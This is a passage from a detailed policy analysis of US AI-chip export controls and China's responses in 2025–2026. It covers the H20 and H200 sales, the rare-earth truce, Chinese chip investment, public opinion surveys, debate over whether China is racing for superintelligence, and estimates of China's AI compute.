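This settlement fits the bargaining explanation best. If Beijing believed the chip controls were a bid for permanent superiority, one might expect it to have held out for their removal while it had so much leverage. It may have judged that Washington would never agree, or that a year without new restrictions would help Chinese chipmakers more than a fight over the old ones. China also kept the licence requirements of April 2025, which let it slow shipments without an announcement. American officials have repeatedly complained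 that magnets were arriving too slowly, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

### The restraint of November 2026

The remote-access rule tested the truce a year later. The Business Times described a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting its minerals. On 9 November MOFCOM extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). BIS announced its rule a week later, and MOFCOM threatened countermeasures the next day.

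The suspension of the 2024 minerals ban was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse, but on 24 November MOFCOM extended it to 27 January 2027, while keeping the ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Beijing had several reasons to be patient. Xi had just hosted Trump in Shenzhen and was due to meet him again in December. Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict chip controls, had returned as Nvidia's chief executive with Trump's help the day before the extension. Xi also wants stable relations until a party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told reporters that American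 agencies had "different practices" and that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted.

The extension shows that Beijing valued the truce more than immediate punishment for this rule, but Beijing may still have thought the rule harmful. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. A person familiar with the AI developer Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year (Lin, 2026, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

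The extension also does not show that Chinese leaders disbelieve their own accusation. A government that feared lasting American superiority would have good reason to avoid a fight until it could replace the foreign chips and rented compute it still needed, though a government concerned mainly with tariffs would also have avoided one. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States "within the next two to three years".

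The restraint is harder to reconcile with a belief that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A leadership that expected to lose its independence within a year or two would have little reason to protect a truce over tariffs and aircraft orders. Even so, the extension lasts only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA (2026) that it eased only restrictions aimed at the United States and that China's general licensing rules remained. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China had kept "a re-escalation switch". The extension also ends three weeks before the 17 February deadline for existing overseas data centres to get American licences, so Beijing can see how strictly BIS handles the applications before many Chinese companies lose access.

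### Spending on chips and tools

China can easily use mineral exports in bargaining because it can resume them at any time. Factories and machines take years to build, so China's spending on them is better evidence of what its leaders expect.

China's drive for self-reliance began well before October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion), and a second in 2019 with 204 billion yuan ($29 billion). In an April 2016 speech, Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. Chinese investors were also trying to buy foreign chip companies. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how the Obama administration blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American assets of Aixtron, a German chip equipment maker, and how a 2015 Chinese offer for the American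 chipmaker Fairchild failed.

Spending continued to rise after the first chip rule. A third national fund, created in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), as much as the first two combined. But sales of chipmaking equipment in China show no sudden break in 2022. According to the industry association SEMI, they more than doubled from $13 billion in 2019 to $30 billion in 2021, before the controls, then dipped in 2022 and reached $50 billion in 2024, about two-thirds above the 2021 level. These totals include purchases by foreign-owned factories in China, and much of the money went to foreign toolmakers, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling machines before Washington could ban them.

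Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, is a better indicator of domestic supply. It doubled from about 15 billion yuan in 2022 to 30 billion in 2024. However, it had already grown by half in 2022, and the controls came too late that year to explain most of that growth.

Washington began cutting off Huawei in 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, so some of the growth before the first chip rule in October 2022 was already a response to American pressure. Even without export controls, China would have had an economic reason to want a domestic chip industry, because it was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil.

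China's effort changed more clearly in kind than in amount. In the mid-2010s, China was trying to buy its way into the global chip industry. By December 2025, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production capacity from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a secret programme in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though the machine had not yet made working chips. Beijing was accepting less proven tools and higher costs to depend less on foreign suppliers. If it were using the accusation of containment only as a bargaining tool, it would have had little reason to impose those costs on its own companies. Chinese officials also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips after Washington had agreed to sell them.

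This is the best evidence in China's conduct that its fears are sincere, but it does not show that Chinese leaders believe the official charge that the United States wants permanent superiority. To justify the expense, they need only think that Washington might cut off supplies whenever it suits an American president, and protecting young domestic industries is an old aim of Chinese economic policy in any case.

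### Is China racing for superintelligence?

If Chinese leaders thought that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, they would presumably try to build it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that they are not trying. He calls the story of a race between the two countries "the most dangerous fiction", because Americans who believe it may provoke China into starting one. He argues, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race is mostly between American companies. Many of the people who promote the story also stand to profit from it through investments, looser regulation or government contracts.

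Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and write that China is not obviously behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that China may feel compelled to try if the American story takes hold. Their evidence on China comes largely from existing commentary, including that of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo, so it adds only modest independent support.

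Chinese government plans mostly support them. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and to bring adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 90% by 2030. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would need. China's top economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every country that adopted them without giving any one country permanent control over the others.

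Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. He said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they are pursuing AGI. These statements show that some Chinese developers are racing to build AGI, or at least want investors to think so, but not that the state has adopted the same goal. The state could do so quickly, though, because it has so much power over the companies.

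Other evidence fits the sceptics' account less well. In a 2017 plan, the government set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, and a Reuters report that officials had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Each of these steps could be part of a race for superintelligence, but a large country could also take them to develop an important industry and protect its secrets.

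A more serious difficulty is that the controls themselves may explain why China is not racing harder. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. China's emphasis on cheap, widely used AI could reflect either a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in racing, so it is weak evidence of what China would do with unlimited compute.

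By the same test, the United States would hardly count as racing for superintelligence either. It has no central project to build it, and Rendall and colleagues note that its repeated loosening of the chip controls does not look like the policy of a government set on winning a race. In both countries, companies are competing hard while governments pursue several aims at once. But American officials, unlike the Chinese government, talk openly about winning.

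On the available evidence, the Chinese state is competing for economic strength and technological independence and is not visibly racing for superintelligence. This matches its official accusations against the US, which concern technology and development in general.

### Evidence about beliefs

Chinese scholars who study the United States have described their leaders' suspicions for years. Wang Jisi of Peking University, among the best known, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that people in Beijing widely saw American policy as an attempt, driven by fear and envy, to contain China. His account is useful because he knows many officials and has long argued for better relations. But he was writing for American readers and may have wanted to persuade them to soften their policies. He was also describing elite opinion in general, not reporting a survey or named interviews.

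The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* finds that many ordinary internet users share the suspicion and think Western countries fear China's rise and intend to contain it. But people who discuss foreign policy online don't represent the whole country, and censors influence what they read and write.

Experiments can separate the effect of American policy from existing dislike of the United States. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which American trade restrictions reduced people's support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave similar results. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular, while others became less open to trade with foreigners in general. This suggests that American restrictions provoke resentment, but the experiments measured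 support for cooperation, not beliefs about American aims.

The largest recent survey asked directly about chip controls. The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, and Emory University questioned 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026, drawn from a commercial panel to match the population on age, sex and region. According to The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, 73% saw the United States as a national security threat. Of those, 80% (about 58% of everyone surveyed) cited American influence on trade and economics as one reason. Asked how China should respond to continued chip restrictions, 40% chose limiting rare-earth exports, 35% chose investing more in China's own chip industry, 21% chose getting around the restrictions through third countries, and only 4% chose negotiating.

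These answers are evidence against domestic mobilisation as the main explanation of Chinese policy. In the same survey, 62% wanted their government to retaliate in a trade war even if doing so hurt China's economy. China's leaders could have sought popularity by letting the minerals ban return in November 2026, but they extended the suspension. The public was also less fatalistic than the official language of containment suggests, since 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually.

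*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports an earlier telephone survey of 1,002 adults, conducted from April to June 2025, which found that opinion could move quickly. After the two governments announced a tariff deal on 12 May, the share calling the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The margin of error was about 4 points for the whole sample and larger for the groups interviewed before and after the deal, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. People convinced that Washington wanted to keep China down permanently would have had little reason to change their minds over a temporary cut in tariffs.

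As is usual with polling in China, respondents to both surveys may hide opinions that could get them into trouble, and they get much of their information about the United States from state media. More importantly, neither the surveys nor the experiments measure what China's leaders believe. Xi and the few people around him make the decisions, and nobody outside that group has been able to question them systematically.

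One second-hand account shows an American document affecting Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it is a complaint about the plan's effect on debate within China, which an official statement about hegemony would not reveal.

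## What happened when Washington loosened the controls

The Trump administration agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H20 AI chip in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 in December, both of which US rules had been blocking. Chinese officials had complained about such restrictions since 2022, yet both times they kept most of the chips out. These episodes are the closest thing to a test of whether looser controls would change how Beijing interprets American aims. The test is imperfect, partly because American officials said on television that the sales would hold Chinese chipmakers back.

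### The H20, April to October 2025

When Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia said this would cost it $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to reverse the decision. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light to sell China*.

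The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted the US to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that China would keep buying. Quartz quoted him as saying he wanted to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that "addicted" recalls the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century, which Chinese historians treat as the start of a century of national humiliation.

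Lutnick also told Reuters that the H20 was part of the trade deal under which China had resumed shipping rare-earth magnets. MOFCOM contradicted him on 18 July. According to the translation in Wang (2025), *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*, the ministry said that the United States had already lifted the restrictions covered by that deal and had since approved the H20 on its own initiative. This gave Washington some credit, but it also meant that China owed nothing in return. Asked about American officials who did not want China to replace imported chips entirely, the ministry replied that "suppression and containment lead nowhere" and complained again about the May warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

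Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, repeated the American reasoning on Fox News on 30 July that the sales were a way to avoid speeding up China's own chip development (Pan, 2025, *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*). A day later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off.

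The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It did not identify an actual backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator's evidence was thin, but its worry had some basis, since members of Congress were proposing to track chips to catch smugglers. Their proposals gave Beijing a reason to refuse chips that Chinese companies could buy legally.

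In August, officials sent notices to Chinese companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot (1)* (2025). The *Financial Times* reported that three agencies had intensified their campaign because leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". A source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said the speech gave officials "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips. This more measured account is easier to believe because Beijing had wanted a domestic industry for years, and Chinese companies had been testing Huawei's and Cambricon's chips more seriously since the April ban.

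In exchange for permission to sell the H20 in China, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August the government had still not issued a regulation to put this into effect. The arrangement undercut the security case for the April ban, because the payment would not reduce any risk the chip posed.

Nvidia had thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October if the politics allowed. It sold about $50 million worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. Gregory Allen, a chip analyst at CSIS, had told Semafor in July that he was confident of large sales because export controls had left Huawei's chips "lousy". He may have been right about Huawei's chips, but Chinese companies were not free to choose between those and Nvidia's.

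### A truce without chips

The truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in Busan on 30 October 2025 left the American chip controls in place. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively".

Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, found the approval baffling. Trump had won the truce without offering any chips, and now seemed to be allowing their sale without getting anything in return. The approval may have been a delayed concession for the truce or an attempt to improve relations before the next summit. Or it may have had little to do with China, since Huang had spent months lobbying for it.

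Trump set the government's share at 25% this time. His officials turned the fee into an import tax, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On their way from Taiwan to China, the chips pass through the United States, where they can be taxed and an independent laboratory can test their performance and security. The licence conditions that BIS published in January 2026 require this testing, along with volume limits and customer checks.

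### Where the H200s went

Two days after Trump's announcement, Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips after US export* (2025) relayed reports that Alibaba and ByteDance wanted to place large orders and that Chinese regulators had called in the big technology firms to ask how many chips they needed. Beijing then required the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, to approve every purchase, rather than allowing or banning them all outright.

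By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Sizeable deliveries began in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacked the data-centre capacity to run them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that the 500,000 H200s Nvidia was then holding would need about 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts available across all of Hong Kong's data centres.

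| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million (H200s and AMD's MI325X) |
| Washington approved | 879,000 (H200s and MI325Xs) |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Known deliveries to the mainland by November 2026 | about 10,000 H200s each for several large companies, plus small quantities by indirect routes |

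The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the first two figures on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The committee's release also showed that 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of alleged military-linked companies.

The idle chips in Hong Kong had a lot of computing power. If 600,000 H200s could work together at 40% efficiency, they would repeat Meta's 2024 training run in about two days. Chinese companies badly wanted them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

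On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping H200s or other licensed chips of that generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. The sales were small compared with the roughly $108 billion in total revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter, which included none from AI processors in China.

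Kress gave no reason for stopping. Beijing was still holding up imports, but Washington had announced the remote-access rule a day earlier, and Huang, the loudest advocate of selling to China, had resigned five days before. It would be guesswork to call the halt simply a Chinese rejection or an American withdrawal.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the investor who led AI policy in Trump's White House, and Huang argued that refusing to sell would build up the competitor Washington feared. AI developers write programs using a chipmaker's own software tools, which Nvidia calls CUDA, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. They reasoned that a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to switch, so Huawei loses the company's money and the bug reports and complaints that would help Huawei improve.

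A ban gives Huawei a protected market in the world's second-largest economy and time to fix its products before selling them abroad. Sacks said that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025). Huang often pointed out that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. Much of the world's new AI software will be written for whatever chips they use.

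*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that Chinese orders help pay for the next generation of American chips. On this view, Washington gives up little by selling the H200, which by late 2026 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, and gains more time before China can do without American suppliers. ITIF objected to the 25% fee because it makes Nvidia less competitive against its rivals.

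There was good evidence that Chinese developers preferred Nvidia. DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, and a manager at a Chinese cloud company told Reuters in December 2025 that developers still relied on Nvidia to train leading Chinese models. If developers had been free to choose, the sales might have worked much as Sacks hoped.

### One argument, two audiences

The policy succeeds only if Huawei does worse than it otherwise would. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Trump himself said the H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. Chinese officials had long accused Washington of trying to hold back their country's technology, and now an American president was giving that as a reason to sell to them. Depending on American chips would also leave Chinese companies exposed to the next change of policy, and they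 had just seen with the April ban how quickly policy could change.

Officials said these things publicly because they had to persuade other Americans. On 21 January 2026, a week after BIS eased its policy on the H200, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The president would have had an even harder time defending the sales as a gesture of goodwill towards Beijing. The White House instead insisted that it remained committed to American AI dominance, which was the explanation most likely to win support in Washington but least likely to reassure China.

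It also kept the sales from being credible evidence that Washington wasn't seeking dominance, since a government that wanted dominance and believed Sacks would have gladly sold the H200.

The argument even implies tighter controls elsewhere. Phillips-Robins notes that using Nvidia to take customers from Chinese chipmakers would work best if Washington also restricted those chipmakers' access to chipmaking tools. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists, similarly argued that selling China more high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei make the chips that Nvidia's were meant to displace. If fully carried out, the policy would give China more finished chips and fewer means of making its own. Beijing had no reason to find this reassuring, since the tool controls could make an American lead last.

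### What the critics replied

"This decision is nuts," Jake Sullivan told *The New York Times* about the H200. He thought the United States was giving away its advantage and that China's leaders could not believe their luck. Prices on China's unofficial market showed that he was right about the chips' value. But China's leaders then left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with his view that they were delighted.

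Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called it "a delusion" to think the H200 would keep China reliant on American chips, because Beijing would go on building its own industry whatever Washington sold. Phillips-Robins expected the Chinese government to force companies to keep buying from Huawei and to let in foreign chips only where Chinese ones fell short. American sales would then add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

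Something close to this happened in July 2026, when Chinese officials told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), where those were more competitive. David Sacks had conceded much of the point within days of the H200 approval, saying in Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says (2)* (2025) that China had worked out the American strategy and was turning the chips down.

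John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, questioned the premise that Huawei was catching up. In a letter to Lutnick, described in The Straits Times (*US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*), he wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip, made entirely in China, would probably be worse.

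Yet in July 2025 Moolenaar had proposed letting American companies sell China chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. His proposal was close to Lutnick's "one step ahead", though Moolenaar thought the H20 was too far ahead of Chinese chips. Anyone following the debate from Beijing would have seen Americans largely agreeing that they should keep China behind and disagreeing about how to do it.

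Sullivan and Tal Feldman made a more careful case for strict controls in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They argued that the right policy depends on whether AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence or levelling off, and that a quick advance would justify tightening controls as far as officials could enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the same test to defend the H200 sales on the grounds that progress had stalled, but AI clearly kept advancing through the rest of 2026. The commentary also argued, more convincingly, that Chinese companies had built capable models despite the controls, in at least one case using only Chinese chips.

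### Goodwill, weakness or a trap

If the offers had changed Beijing's view of the United States, one would expect some change in what Chinese officials said and did afterwards.

| American step | What Chinese officials said | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| H20 promised, July 2025 | Opposed "malicious blockade and suppression"; asked for more restrictions to go | Summoned Nvidia; discouraged purchases |
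| H200 approved, December 2025 | Favoured "mutual benefit through cooperation" | Reviewed every order; admitted few chips |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | "Economic coercion"; threatened countermeasures | Extended its suspension of the minerals ban |

Chinese officials used milder language in December than in July, but Trump's H200 announcement explains little of the change, because the softer tone came before it. A few days before the announcement, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would buy AMD's chips. Spokesperson Lin Jian said he hoped Washington would take "concrete actions" to keep supply chains stable, according to Fudan University. After the announcement, the Chinese embassy in Washington said almost exactly the same thing. The October truce is a better explanation for the milder language.

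China's conduct changed even less. It discouraged purchases after both offers, and its most conciliatory act, extending the minerals suspension, followed a new American restriction. None of this suggests that Chinese leaders took the sales as goodwill, which they might have reciprocated by buying freely or making concessions. The only sign of warmth from them is Trump's report that Xi had responded positively.

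Some American analysts thought Beijing saw weakness. A contributor to *Chips and Soybeans* argued in September 2025 that China had cut off magnets to persuade Washington that it had all the leverage, and had then won concessions, including the H20, for little or nothing. Burnham (2025), in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, likewise saw the H200 approval as a retreat by a government afraid of losing its trade ties. If Chinese leaders did see weakness, they would be expected to press for more, and in the summer of 2025 Chinese officials did ask for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory. They may even have rejected the H20 to get a better chip, and Washington offered them the H200 five months after it offered the H20. But China did not let the H200 in, as it would be expected to if it had been holding out for that chip.

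Suspicion of a trap better explains why Beijing rationed the H200. Governments that expect a supplier to use their dependence against them will buy only what they cannot do without, and Beijing's rationing followed this pattern. It suggests that Chinese leaders worried more about relying on American chips than about falling behind for a year or two. If they had believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, they would probably have taken every chip they could get.

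The refusals cannot prove that Beijing believed its own accusations, because ordinary protectionism would have produced the same rationing. A government building up its own chip industry would shield Huawei and Cambricon from Nvidia even if it trusted Washington completely. Lutnick and Hassett did, however, make it easier for officials who wanted protection to present it as self-defence.

Disputes over tariffs and rare earths also make the loosening harder to interpret. Washington offered to allow sales of the H20 within weeks of a deal over magnets, and of the H200 within weeks of the Busan truce, so Chinese leaders could easily conclude that their pressure had produced both offers, whatever Trump intended. The loosening was also limited, because Trump allowed sales only of particular chips, under licences that officials could revoke, and kept the Biden administration's main restrictions.

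Few people in Beijing could have expected the openings to last. When the H20 returned, Zhang Guobin, who runs a Chinese electronics website, said the administration's abrupt shifts made it hard to know how long any opening would last. By November 2026 Chinese officials could see, as an economist told NDTV, that one part of the administration was behind the new curbs while another wanted to keep selling. They also expected Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls from January.

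Huang's troubles made the position even more uncertain. He resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump urged it to, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. A prudent Chinese planner would not build an industry on American chip policy if that policy could depend so heavily on an executive's friendship with the president.

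Beijing suspended its newest rare-earth controls in the Busan truce, partly in return for a pause in the American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It made no concession in return for access to the H20 or H200 chips. That may mean Chinese leaders value a halt to new restrictions more than American chips, though the truce also covered tariffs, and it is impossible to tell how much of Beijing's concession was for the tariff terms.

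## How much security the controls buy

How much security Washington would lose by relaxing the controls depends on how well they work. The controls could limit China's total compute, its ability to make chips, the quality of its best AI models, or the strength of its armed forces. Analysts can estimate compute and chip output reasonably well, and model quality roughly. They know least about military strength, although BIS gives it as the reason for the rules.

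### China's total compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The cooling could support 286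 megawatts across four buildings, three of them already running. This is between the capacities of the site's backup generators (230 megawatts) and its substation (304 megawatts), so the electricity estimate is fairly reliable. The chip count is less certain, partly because Epoch relied on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were full.

Estimates for the whole country vary much more. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives the institute's estimates of how much of the current supply Chinese companies rent or smuggle, and The Business Times gives the institute's forecast for the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented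 chips at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of China's total, which implies about 6 million overall.

| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | nearly a quarter | a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million | a fifth | – |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 8.8 million | nearly a third | 7% |

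The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the November rule on remote access, so the forecast indicates how much compute the rule could take away. Its smuggling figures are hard to reconcile. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000, but 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000, even though most chips already in China should still be running in 2027. The two percentages probably count different things. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

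In April 2026 two ChinaTalk writers tried to check the national total separately. One worked from supply, counting chips, and reached about 2.7 million. The other worked from demand in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do, and reached 2.8 million. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the demand estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 chips and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment (558,000 / 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million). The writer considered 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

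The controls are only part of the reason China has less compute. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so Chinese companies would probably own fewer chips even without them. But the largest Chinese companies have wanted far more chips than Washington would allow. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent. Applying takes little effort, though, so the two companies may have asked for more than they would have bought.

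ChinaTalk also modelled the effect of the remote-access rule on the large clusters that developers need to train leading models, where rented chips make up a third of China's supply. For every 10% of this renting that the rule stops, China would reach a given level of compute a little over a month later by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop about half of the renting to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. How much it stops depends heavily on how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the rented chips, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

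### What China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share is only 6%. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American output. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) puts it below 1%, but counts only the 750,000 newest chips, while Epoch includes older models that Huawei builds from stockpiled parts.

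The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before Washington restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing the generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

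SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has trouble too. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

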